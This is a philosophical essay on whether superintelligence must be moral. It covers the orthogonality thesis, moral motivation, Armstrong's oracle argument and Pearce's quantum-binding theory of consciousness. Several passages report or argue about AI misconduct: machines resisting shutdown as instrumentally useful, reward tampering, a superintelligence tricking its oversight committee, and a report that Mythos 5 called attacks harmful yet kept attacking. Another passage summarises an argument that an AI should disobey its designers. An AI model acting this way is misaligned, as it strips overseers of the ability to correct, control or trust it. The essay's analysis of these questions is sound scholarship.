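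In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung reports that about 65% of specialists in metaethics favour realism and 41% favour internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower. Many internalists also accept only a weak version, on which other motives can outweigh moral ones.

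Someone who used the survey's 62% as the probability of realism and kept Adelstein's 0.59 for the rest would put the chance that the thesis is false at about 37%, though the share of philosophers who believe something isn't the probability that it is true.

### Whether a dangerous machine would question its goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict that machines will escape our control, they mean general intelligence, like ours but greater. When they defend the orthogonality thesis, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal, but they don't think it is enough to make a machine a threat to human survival.

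A chess program is superhuman at chess and harmless. It would become a threat only if it could reason beyond the game and see that it might win more often by seizing computers or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could reason this broadly couldn't also ask whether winning at chess is worth it. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that is supposed to be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They consider it arbitrary to allow the first thought but not the second.

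They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps reconsidering which problem to solve and may choose to lose a battle in order to win the war. But her wider view helps her win the war, a goal she hasn't questioned. The same could be true of a machine that reconsiders which problem to solve.

Häggström replies that the Go program could certainly *consider* whether some things matter more than Go, but Müller and Cannon's argument requires it to *conclude* that they do. More intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go" to this program, it will correctly conclude that keeping promises is no better than breaking them unless doing so affects the number of wins.

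The program would also need a standard for deciding whether to replace its goal, and Häggström thinks it would normally use the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, so it would usually keep its goal. He describes an exception in which a more powerful machine offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer switches to protecting ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find if the maximizer refuses. The maximizer would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

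The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't find out that protecting ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it changed its goal for that reason, its goal was never just to maximize paperclips. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which would be false if the Tall Order were true. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't claim to have refuted it.

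Dung's reply to Müller and Cannon avoids this problem. He accepts that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals, and that it might write the best ethics papers in the world. But having an ability doesn't give a machine a motive to use it. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it has no reason to revise that goal in light of its own papers.

Dung also considers the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers might find it hard to build a superintelligence without moral abilities. Dung answers that these would still be abilities, not goals. This reply may overlook that "responding" to someone's distress could include being moved by it. But Railton is describing what would happen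 by default, and he doesn't say that an amoral superintelligence is impossible.

The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people reflect on their goals and change them. Dung suggests that our final goals may instead be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This answer is fairly weak, because a hunger striker can put a cause ahead of eating. His point that machines may differ from us is more convincing. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward function, which scores what the system does, and train the system to get high scores. They can make it very skilled at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to keep moving in circles because this earned points.

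Dung leaves open whether engineers could also use almost any reward to train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. He thinks critics can undermine the orthogonality thesis only by showing that a machine needs certain goals to acquire certain abilities.

### Petersen's argument from learning a goal

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) comes closer to showing this. Even a simple-sounding instruction like "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips so flimsy that they snap in use. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks a machine with a complex goal would have to learn what the goal is.

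It is hard to see how a machine, or anything else, could learn a final goal. If it checks its goal against some further standard, then that standard was its real goal, and if it has no standard, it is just changing its goal arbitrarily. Petersen proposes that the machine look for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and desires until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond question. People seem to do something like this. When Ebenezer Scrooge starts to value cheer above money, we think he has found a better goal, not just a different one.

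Coherence alone doesn't make anyone good. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximize suffering. Petersen therefore adds an argument about identity, using Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks a coherent agent would cooperate with its future selves rather than work against them like this.

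Software can copy itself, so a machine would find no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants. Petersen argues that it would likewise see itself as continuing its designers' projects, and so would try to learn what they wanted. They presumably wanted paperclips that people could use, which requires leaving people alive. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, so the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks ethical reasoning is plausibly this process of reconciling goals.

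The step back to the designers is the weakest part of the argument. A woman can know why her parents wanted her to be a dentist and still become a sculptor without being incoherent. Most of us know that natural selection shaped us to reproduce, but we don't infer that we should have as many children as possible. Similarly, a machine could understand why its designers wanted useful paperclips and still settle on tiny, useless ones, which would be just as coherent a goal.

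Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also accepts that his argument may not apply to a goal simple enough to program directly. He thinks we would be in serious trouble if someone could specify a paperclip precisely by its alloy, shape and size, and a machine with the goal of making more of them could become superintelligent.

### Arguments from 2025 and 2026

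Large language models, which learn from human writing, offer another way for machines to acquire complex values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that these models absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. This argument doesn't require moral realism. He adds that an intelligence separated from such values would be overwhelmed by the number of things it might have to consider, and that no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function.

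If Heylighen is right about the calculation, a perfect paperclip maximizer is impossible, but a very good one may still be possible. No chess program can examine every possible game, yet the best programs beat every human player. A model can also learn human values without sharing them. It learns from the writing of both good people and swindlers, and swindlers also need to know what people care about.

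*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whatever its designers want, and that it would be morally obliged to disobey its designers if they had given it mistaken values. The argument depends on the AI being a "genuine moral agent", which already seems to imply that it cares about morality. Clippy could know all the same truths without being a moral agent in this sense.

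Even if the argument succeeds, the machine might still kill us. Häggström notes that if the true morality required it to create as much pleasure as possible, it would have strong moral reasons to turn us into utilitronium. Adelstein accepts this kind of possibility and says that if killing us were objectively good, we shouldn't try to prevent it.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill ask whether future society as a whole will converge on the right moral view and also be motivated to promote what is good. They think a very good future is more likely to come from partial agreement and compromise between groups that still disagree. Like Häggström, they treat finding the moral truth and acting on it as separate requirements.

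### What ordinary people expect

Armstrong wrote his paper to counter the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found that this instinct is common, at least in Britain. They ran nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants in total. In the five main studies, people read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI and answered questions about his or its character.

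In one study, 695 participants read that experts had rated the agent extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Those who read about a highly intelligent agent expected it to be more moral, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI. In another, 739 participants read about an agent that started very low in one of these traits and improved dramatically after a breakthrough. For example, Tom took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent. When the agent became more intelligent, participants rated it as more moral than before, and the increase was larger for OmegaAI than for Tom.

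People might have meant only that intelligent agents know more about morality. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms and explaining judgments, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

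A study put these questions to 362 people. The breakthrough raised their ratings of moral competence by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale for both agents, and their ratings of moral motivation by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. So participants expected a machine that was better at achieving its goals to have kinder goals as well.

These participants compared a very unintelligent agent with a superhuman one. Some may have thought the unintelligent OmegaAI was too simple to be motivated by anything, in which case we would learn little from their answers about what happens at higher levels of intelligence. But in two pilot studies, the AI started at about the level of current models, and people still expected it to become more moral as its intelligence increased.

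Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how greater intelligence would change an agent, and the participants expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. The results on danger varied across the other studies. All the studies used short written descriptions, so they may not predict how people would treat a real machine.

These participants expected kindness even when they had a definition of intelligence that left it out, so they were probably predicting that the agent would be kind rather than reporting what "intelligent" means. Intuitions about intelligence can be good evidence of what the word means, and if most people thought that "intelligent" implied "kind", a definition like Pearce's would at least fit ordinary usage.

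The prediction may be roughly right about the AI systems people use now. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgments, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. The participants in the studies had no experience with a superintelligence, with or without such training. Myers and Everett accept that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. Adelstein was right that being able to imagine Clippy doesn't show that it could exist, but we also can't rule it out because we find it hard to believe in.

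## Why knowing what is right might not lead to doing it

Suppose there are moral facts and a superintelligence has discovered them. It knows that torturing Omar would be wrong, just as it knows that water contains hydrogen. Critics of the orthogonality thesis still have to show that this knowledge would give the machine a motive to leave Omar alone, and that this motive would outweigh its others. Häggström's third condition combines these two requirements, but an argument that supports one may not support the other.

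### The amoralist

Philosophers test the link between moral judgment and motivation by imagining an amoralist, someone who seems to make sincere moral judgments but doesn't care about them. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir describes a man, Patrick, who could help a victim of political persecution without apparent risk to himself. When a woman who risked her social position to help such a victim tells Patrick that he has a moral duty to help too, he agrees but can't be bothered.

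Externalists take Patrick at his word, while some internalists say that by "duty" he means only what other people call a duty.

Externalists also appeal to real cases, and Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and people with depression, but neither case is decisive. Research on psychopathy mostly measures what people recognise and feel, not whether they sincerely judge their own acts to be wrong. A depressed man may believe that he ought to visit his sick mother yet feel no inclination to get out of bed, but many internalists allow for this. In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, Lenman denies that moral judgments always suffice to motivate us, and says that internalism is more plausible if things like moral weakness can defeat the motivation.

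Lenman's main target is David Brink, who defended externalism in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). Brink thinks the amoralist's question "Why should I be moral?" makes sense, even if it has a good answer. He attributes ordinary moral motivation to human psychology. If most people are sympathetic to some degree, most will have some desire to treat others as morality requires. Moral motivation would then be common and predictable, but some people might lack it, and other motives could outweigh it.

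Like Sinhababu, Brink is a moral realist whose theory fits the orthogonality thesis, since a machine without sympathy could know the moral facts and ignore them. David Copp (1991) objected that Brink's realism can't explain the normativity of moral judgments, which is roughly their authority over what we should do. This is a serious objection to Brink's account of morality, but it doesn't show that knowing the moral facts would motivate the machine to act on them.

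Another view, called internalism, helps Clippy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams held that someone has a reason to do something only if what they already care about could motivate them to do it. Clippy cares only about paperclips, so on this view it may have no reason to spare Omar.

### Michael Smith's internalism

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defends a weaker internalism, on which if you judge that it would be right to do something, either you have some motivation to do it or you are being irrational. The depressed man is not a counterexample to this view, and neither is Patrick if his indifference is irrational.

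Smith's main argument is about what happens when a good person changes her mind about what she ought to do. Suppose Nora has promised to meet a friend and comes across a stranger who needs help. At first she thinks she should keep her promise, and she wants to. Then she decides she ought to help the stranger instead. If she is a good person, she will now want to do that. Smith asks why her motivation follows her judgment so reliably.

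An internalist can say that Nora's judgment itself produces her new motivation, provided that she is rational. An externalist has to explain the motivation by adding a desire. Smith thinks only a desire to do whatever is right would keep her motivation in line with her moral opinions whenever they change. Nora would then want to help the stranger only because helping is right. Smith calls caring only about rightness itself a fetish, and thinks good people instead care directly about things like whether a stranger is hurt.

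Externalists have a good answer, which is that Nora can care about the stranger directly and also want to do what is right. The desire to do right is useful when direct concern fails. An exhausted nurse who has lost all sympathy for a rude patient may still want to treat him properly. The desire can also lead to new direct concerns. Someone who becomes convinced that fish feel pain may at first stop eating them only because she thinks it is wrong, and later come to care about the fish. Neither person seems to have a fetish. Brink, Copp and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord all criticised Smith's theory in 1997, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation* also lists a reply by Smith from that year.

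Smith argues that a moral belief could motivate because believing that an act is right is roughly believing that we would all want it done if we were fully rational. Someone who believes this but has no desire to do the act is incoherent by her own standards. His explanation requires that fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things, whatever they wanted at first. Yudkowsky's case against universally compelling arguments doesn't directly refute this, because Smith makes no claim about irrational minds.

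Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) tries to show that rational agents must accept the same basic morality. Anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and some well-being to do so. Gewirth argues that agents must therefore claim a right to both, and that because they claim these rights on the ground that they are agents, they must grant them to every other agent. Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* mentions that A. Kornai considered this a worthwhile starting point for work on AI morality.

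The doubtful step is the one from needing something to claiming a right to it. Clippy can see that it needs electricity without thinking that anyone ought to supply it. It can also see that other agents need food and freedom, and use these facts in its plans. If it never claims a right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant one to anyone else.

### What internalism would not prove

Even if internalism is true, it doesn't apply to a machine that predicts moral judgments without making any. Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has learned to apply colour words reliably. People disagree about whether she fully understands the words, and Smith thinks the amoralist may similarly use "right" and "wrong" accurately without making real moral judgments.

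Suppose Clippy correctly labels every plan "wrong" or "permissible". An externalist might say that Clippy makes moral judgments that don't motivate it, while an internalist will say that it makes none, but they can agree about what Clippy will do to Omar.

To refute the orthogonality thesis, an internalist would have to add that every superintelligence must make moral judgments in the full sense. The best support for this claim may come from philosophers such as Margaret Little and John McDowell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a particular kind of moral belief, tied to a broad understanding of how to live, necessarily motivates whoever has it, so anyone who isn't motivated has failed to understand something. This resembles Pearce's view of sociopaths, and it would mean that Clippy's knowledge was incomplete.

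McDowell also doubts that an outsider could learn to apply words like "kind" correctly without at least appreciating the outlook of the people who use them. If he is right, Clippy would need to appreciate that outlook to label plans accurately. But we can often appreciate an outlook without sharing it. An atheist historian, for example, may be very good at predicting what a medieval monk would consider sinful.

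Lu treats moral reasoning and the intention to act morally as separate abilities. Lu thinks an AI needs both, and the ability to reflect on its principles, to have an ethics of its own. A self-driving car that avoids pedestrians because of preprogrammed rules doesn't show an intention to act morally.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., October 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes replaying a cybersecurity test in simulation. As Anthropic's Mythos 5 was given more evidence that its target was a real person, it more often called the attack harmful in answer to separate questions, but it attacked just as often. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less, though they were also more likely to suspect a test of their alignment. The Mythos 5 result illustrates a gap between a model's answers and its actions, but it doesn't settle the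 philosophical dispute, because an internalist can deny that those answers were sincere moral judgments.

Even a machine that makes moral judgments and is moved by them might still torture Omar for enough paperclips, because internalism implies only that the moral motive has some strength. The critics need that motive to be stronger than any competing desire, including the desire for a billion paperclips.

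A realist might answer that moral reasons always outweigh other reasons, so a rational machine would give them the most weight. But the claim that moral reasons outweigh others is about how much weight the machine *should* give them, not how much it will. Someone can think that her duty to her children outweighs any reason to gamble and still gamble with the rent money.

### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom thinks that Hume's theory of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis does not depend on it. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs can motivate on their own.

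An agent might have a standing desire, such as one for paperclips, strong enough to override any belief that would motivate it to do what is right. An agent might also be highly intelligent without having such beliefs. Finally, it might be possible to build a very intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire, in which case a theory about how our beliefs motivate us might not apply to it.

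The first reply is the most useful, because it works even if the machine has all the true moral beliefs and feels motivated to act on them. The second is harder to defend against a realist who thinks moral facts are as easy to discover as other facts. The third depends on whether such a system could be built, but it illustrates that a planning program needn't have a psychology like ours.

Bostrom also considers the strongest form of realism, in which any fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and anyone who fully grasped them would be motivated to act on them. He answers that an agent could still be superb at prediction and planning while lacking some faculty needed for full rationality or for a full grasp of moral facts. He says much the same about Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays.

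Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, so he can accept that rational agents would be good and still hold that intelligent ones might not be. This can look like a trick with definitions, but a critic could still refute him by showing that no machine could be very good at prediction and planning without the faculty that makes rational agents good. He also chose this definition because he wants to know what different systems would do in practice, and a system can fail a philosopher's test of rationality and still be very powerful.

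### Armstrong's argument from construction

Armstrong tries to avoid the debate about moral motivation by asking which machines could exist. In *General purpose intelligence*, he argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any goal, with exceptions much like Bostrom's.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, the idealised agent mentioned earlier. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, then uses the programs' combined predictions to find the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward is a number. If it rises when someone makes a paperclip, AIXI will try to get more paperclips made, and if it rises when someone recovers from malaria, AIXI will try to cure people. The rest of the procedure is the same in both cases. AIXI might also learn to tamper with the reward signal, but Armstrong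 sets aside problems about measuring goals.

No computer could run AIXI, and its computable relatives need enormous resources. So Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal G. The agent would be intelligent enough to find the best possible design. It doesn't matter that the agent itself is impossible, because the question is only whether such a machine could exist.

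However, the best possible machine for pursuing G might still not be very good. A critic could say that no physical machine can combine high intelligence with some goals, so even this designer would fail. Armstrong accepts that the critic can say this, but thinks it has extraordinary consequences. If the critic were right, neither evolution nor any kind of training could produce an efficient agent with goal G, and a society with a million years to work on the problem would fail as well. The society couldn't even pursue G effectively itself, however much it wanted to, and Armstrong thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature. He seems right, since societies have organised themselves efficiently around some terrible goals.

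He then asks which goals we could give a machine of roughly human ability, if we could build one. We could probably give it any goal that some person has had, including those of saints and serial killers. The range could be wider still, because people with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, and a designer could put the gunman and the hostage into one system. The gunman could be a simple program that counts paperclips and erases the rest of the system if there are too few. The hostage would be an intelligent program that wants above all to survive. It would make paperclips as skilfully as if it had always wanted them.

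A superintelligent hostage might find a way to disarm the gunman. Armstrong suggests having a committee of human-level AIs oversee a superintelligence, but he recognises that this would similarly fail if the superintelligence could trick any committee.

Armstrong's best argument about superintelligence resembles Yudkowsky's point that someone could connect a machine that answers questions about paperclips to another that acts on the answers. Armstrong calls the first machine an oracle, meaning a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If we connect it to an ordinary AI whose goal is to make paperclips, the combined system is a superintelligence that pursues paperclips, although the oracle doesn't have that goal. The same oracle would work equally well with an AI whose goal is to feed people. So if no superintelligence could pursue paperclips, nobody could build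 an oracle that answers questions for whoever asks.

A LessWrong commenter objected that oracles might exist even if the orthogonality thesis were false, because an oracle could be one of the few possible combinations of intelligence and goals. The reply was that anyone with an oracle could use it to make the supposedly impossible combinations too.

A critic's best answer is that a superintelligence would understand what the questions were for and refuse to help torture Omar, but the critic has to claim this about every possible oracle. Armstrong notes that any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions and choose between them. It would be strange if a machine could do this for kind goals but lost the ability when someone changed the goal.

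Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of machines that humans could build, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. He finds it more plausible that some goals would be impossible for a superintelligence to have than that all superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals.

### Whether self-improvement would make a machine moral

Müller thought a superintelligence's motives would align with its reason. In the comments under *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, he explained that humans often fail to act on what they know because evolution gave them primitive motives and only weak rationality. He didn't expect the same problem in a much more intelligent agent that was designed or could modify itself.

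Another commenter argued that since we can't build a superintelligence directly, we will have to build an AI that improves itself. To do this, the AI must want to become more rational. Valuing rationality means disvaluing bias and partiality, so the AI wouldn't ignore a valid argument, including one for being moral. The commenter thought this could fail only if there were no good arguments for morality, or if the AI could understand that it should do something and still have no motive to do it.

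The second exception describes Clippy, so the argument doesn't rule Clippy out. The commenter may have thought the exception unlikely because the AI values rationality, but it might value rationality only as a means. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to correct any bias in its sales forecasts, because bad forecasts lead to fewer paperclips. Its preference for paperclips over people doesn't make its forecasts worse, so it has no similar reason to correct that preference.

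If an AI valued rationality for its own sake, and rationality included giving everyone's interests equal weight, it might well become moral. But then its designers would have given it a moral goal from the start. Bostrom allows for a similar case, in which an agent could have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

### Possible minds and likely minds

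The same commenter made the better objection that the mere possibility of making dangerous things does not imply disaster. To show that AI research is dangerous, you need to show that dangerous goals are likely even when the builders are neither malicious nor incompetent.

Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what goals an agent could have is ambiguous. It could mean that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, which he argues for, or that a superintelligence is about as likely to have one goal as another, which he doesn't try to prove. Suppose engineers build 1,000 superintelligences, and 990 are kind because people wanted kind machines and knew how to make them. The orthogonality thesis would still be true in the first sense, because the other ten are superintelligent without being kind.

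Intelligence and kindness might go together in practice for several reasons. Most developers don't want to kill anyone. The easiest way to build a superintelligence might be to copy a human brain, and the copy might keep some human concern for others. Social behaviour might also be very hard to predict without any social feelings.

Heylighen calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because intelligence in living things evolved together with values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be a good reason to expect a machine that develops similarly to have recognisable values, but it is a weaker reason to expect those values to be kind, because evolution also produced wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive.

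Armstrong expects real designers to aim for a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to them that they can't rely on high intelligence to produce good goals and will have to work on the goals directly.

Bostrom doesn't think the thesis makes superintelligences unpredictable. If the designers are competent, we can expect a machine to pursue the goal they gave it. If it began as a copy of a human mind, it may have inherited that person's motives, though they could change as it became more intelligent. We can also predict some of its behaviour without knowing its final goal, because certain things are useful for almost any goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure malaria would both usually have a reason to prevent anyone from switching them off, so we couldn't tell from this behaviour which goal a machine had.

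## Pearce's argument that digital computers cannot be conscious

Pearce thinks a mind has to feel pain to understand how bad it is. If he is right, this understanding can make a machine kind only if the machine can feel. He argues that digital computers will never feel anything because they lack phenomenal binding, the joining of many separate features into one experience.

### The binding problem

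When you watch a red ball roll across the floor, some cells in your brain respond mainly to its colour, others to its shape and others to its movement. Yet you see one red, round, moving ball. The binding problem is to explain how this happens.

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025) distinguish two kinds of binding in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*. Functional binding means matching features correctly, so that when you see a red ball rolling past a blue brick, you don't reach for a blue ball. A machine that sorts toys can do this. Phenomenal binding, which Pearce's argument is about, means having one experience that includes the ball's redness, roundness and movement, instead of three separate experiences in the same head.

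Binding can partly fail after brain damage, as in simultanagnosia (seeing only one object at a time) and akinetopsia (motion blindness). R.M., a patient with damage to both parietal lobes, often saw one letter in the colour of another, even when he had ten seconds to look. Scholte and de Haan (2025) point out in *Beyond binding* that L.M., the best-known patient with akinetopsia, could still see slow movement and also had trouble with some shapes.

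Pearce imagines a grazing animal with both simultanagnosia and akinetopsia. It sees only one lion in an approaching pride, and that lion keeps getting nearer without seeming to move. He thinks this animal would still have a huge advantage over a herd with no binding at all, so natural selection would have favoured binding.

These cases are good evidence that functional binding is useful, but weaker evidence about phenomenal binding, because when R.M. saw a letter in the wrong colour, he still had a single experience of a coloured letter.

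### The argument in five steps

Pearce, in *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Experience is the intrinsic nature of the physical world.
2. Separate bits of experience don't add up to a mind.
3. A digital computer consists of separate states.
4. Only a quantum superposition is a single state that could unite many features.
5. So brains bind by means of superpositions, and digital computers can't bind.

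Physicists can measure an electron's mass and charge and predict how it will move, but this doesn't tell them what an electron is in itself. Pearce follows Bertrand Russell in thinking that our own experience is the one part of the physical world we know from the inside. The first step of his argument is to propose that the rest of the world consists of experience too. In his view, most of the world is what the psychologist William James called "mind-dust", specks of experience that don't belong to any larger subject, so he doesn't conclude that rocks have minds.

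A computer would then consist of experience like everything else, but it would have a mind only if its specks of experience could combine. Pearce thinks they can't. If everyone in the United States pricked a finger at the same moment, there would be millions of small pains but no giant mind in agony. He thinks neurons couldn't form a mind either if they were just separate cells exchanging signals.

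If a mind appeared anyway, not even a complete physics could explain it. Philosophers call this strong emergence, and Pearce compares it to magic. Galen Strawson makes a similar objection to the idea that experience could arise from matter that has none. Goff writes in *Experiences Don't Sum* that Strawson thinks if one thing could emerge from another in a way that not even God could understand, then anything could emerge from anything.

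Pearce illustrates the third step with a thought experiment in Vinding and Pearce (2021), *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*. He imagines replacing every 1 and 0 in a computer program with a tiny fleck of experience, such as a flash of red for each 1 and a flash of green for each 0. The program would run exactly as before. The flashes would stay separate because a program works only if each bit is definitely a 1 or a 0. Pearce thinks faster or more complicated code wouldn't make them merge. He calls the result a "micro-experiential zombie" and says even a program that copied a whole human brain would be one.

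But people who believe in digital minds usually think that a mind depends on how the processing is organised and doesn't require bits to merge. The thought experiment doesn't show that they are wrong, so Pearce has to rely on his second step to rule out their view.

Pearce considers one comparison his opponents might make, to a video-game character, which seems to be a single thing although the code that produces it looks nothing like a character. He answers that the character is a single thing only in the player's mind, and that the screen contains only separate pixels. He is right about the character, but the running program would be a better comparison for a digital mind than the picture it produces.

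The fourth step relies on quantum physics. An electron's spin can be up, down or a combination of the two, called a superposition. A superposition is a single state in its own right, not an up or down state that we are ignorant of. Pearce suggests that the neurons that respond to red, round and moving things briefly form a superposition, so their activity is already a single state and nothing has to join it together.

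It isn't obvious that a superposition provides the right kind of unity. The electron's state combines two *alternatives*, up and down, whereas seeing the ball requires its colour, shape and movement together. Neurons can all be active at once without any superposition. Pearce would have to explain why combining alternatives should turn several features into one experience.

### Tegmark's estimates

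The main physical objection is that superpositions in the brain don't last nearly long enough. When a particle in a superposition interacts with its surroundings, the superposition is lost for all practical purposes. Physicists call this decoherence, and it happens very fast in warm, wet matter such as the brain.

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) calculated how fast decoherence would destroy a superposition in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions enter through its membrane. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of those ions would be both inside and outside the cell. A single ion's collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to destroy the superposition.

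Tegmark estimated that even a neuron that used only one ion would lose its superposition in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, a collision involving any of them will do, so the time is about a million times shorter:

10⁻¹⁴ ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁻²⁰ seconds

A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, which is 10¹⁷ times longer than the superposition lasts. If both were slowed down so that the superposition lasted one second, the neuron would take about three billion years to fire. Tegmark's estimates are rough, but even if they were off by a factor of a billion, the brain would still be far too slow to use these superpositions for thinking.

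Some critics disputed Tegmark's separate estimate that superpositions in microtubules, tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape, last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff had proposed that consciousness depends on quantum states in these tubes. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, raised the estimate to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, and to as much as a tenth of a second on further assumptions. But they accepted Tegmark's result for whole neurons, according to *Quantum Models of Mind*. Their reply doesn't help Pearce, because the superpositions he proposes involve whole neurons.

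### How Pearce turns the objection into a prediction

Pearce accepts that Tegmark's figures are roughly right. He concludes that a mind is a series of these very brief states, between 10¹³ and more than 10²⁰ per second. He compares them to the frames of a film, which look continuous at only 24 per second.

Pearce thinks that every physical state is experiential, however short it is, so he can't accept the obvious reply that being in a state for less than a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) isn't like anything. Each frame would then have to contain the whole experience of watching the ball roll, including the feeling of movement. But in a femtosecond, a ball travelling at ten metres per second moves only about a ten-thousandth of the width of an atom.

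A more serious problem is that equally brief superpositions should also occur in computer chips, so Pearce needs to explain why they would produce a mind in a brain but not in a chip. He answers that superpositions in a chip are noise unrelated to the program, whereas those in the brain match what the brain is perceiving.

To explain the match, Pearce borrows the physicist Wojciech Zurek's idea of quantum Darwinism, in which some quantum states survive contact with their surroundings better than others. He thinks a similar selection in the brain could favour superpositions that correspond to real objects, such as an approaching lion. He admits that he hasn't worked out how this would happen, and says he isn't capable of writing the paper.

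Scientists could test the match, at least in principle. Pearce suggests training a network of living neurons in a dish to recognise several inputs, then using ordinary scanning to find which neurons fire together when it recognises each one. Researchers would then look for superpositions of those neurons with an interferometer. This device detects interference, the pattern that appears when the alternatives in a superposition affect each other. For example, electrons sent through two slits form bands on a screen because each electron is in a superposition of both paths.

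The experiment could have three results:

- There is no interference. Superpositions of neurons don't occur, and Pearce is wrong.
- There is interference, but it involves neurons that have nothing to do with what the network has recognised. The superpositions are noise, and Pearce is wrong.
- The interference involves all of the neurons that fired together and no others. This is what Pearce predicts.

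Nobody has done anything close to this, and Pearce says it is beyond present technology. He mentions interference experiments with fullerenes, molecules of 60 or 70 carbon atoms. By 2019, physicists in Vienna had observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. But these experiments use isolated molecules in a vacuum, whereas a neuron is much larger and has to stay warm and wet to work. In recent posts, Pearce (2026) still leaves the test to "tomorrow's" interferometry.

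Pearce deserves credit for saying what would prove him wrong. The third result would be astonishing, and I would take his theory much more seriously if it occurred, but it wouldn't show that superpositions are the only way to bind. Even if he is wrong about superpositions, digital computers might still lack minds for some other reason. Magnus Vinding, who interviewed him, points out that someone can accept the rest of Pearce's argument and remain undecided about which physical state does the binding.

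### Explanations from neuroscience

In the 1990s, many neuroscientists thought the brain binds features by synchrony. On this theory, the cells that respond to the ball's colour and movement fire in step, about 30 to 70 times per second, and out of step with the cells that respond to the brick. Shadlen and Movshon (1999) argued that the evidence for this was largely indirect. Scholte and de Haan consider the theory largely refuted because synchrony is too weak to link cells more than a few millimetres apart.

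Pearce also thinks that synchrony can't bind separate cells. But he suspects that what looks like synchrony is really superposition, and he states his prediction in terms of neurons that fire in synchrony. If the neurons that respond to the ball don't fire in synchrony, he will have to restate the prediction.

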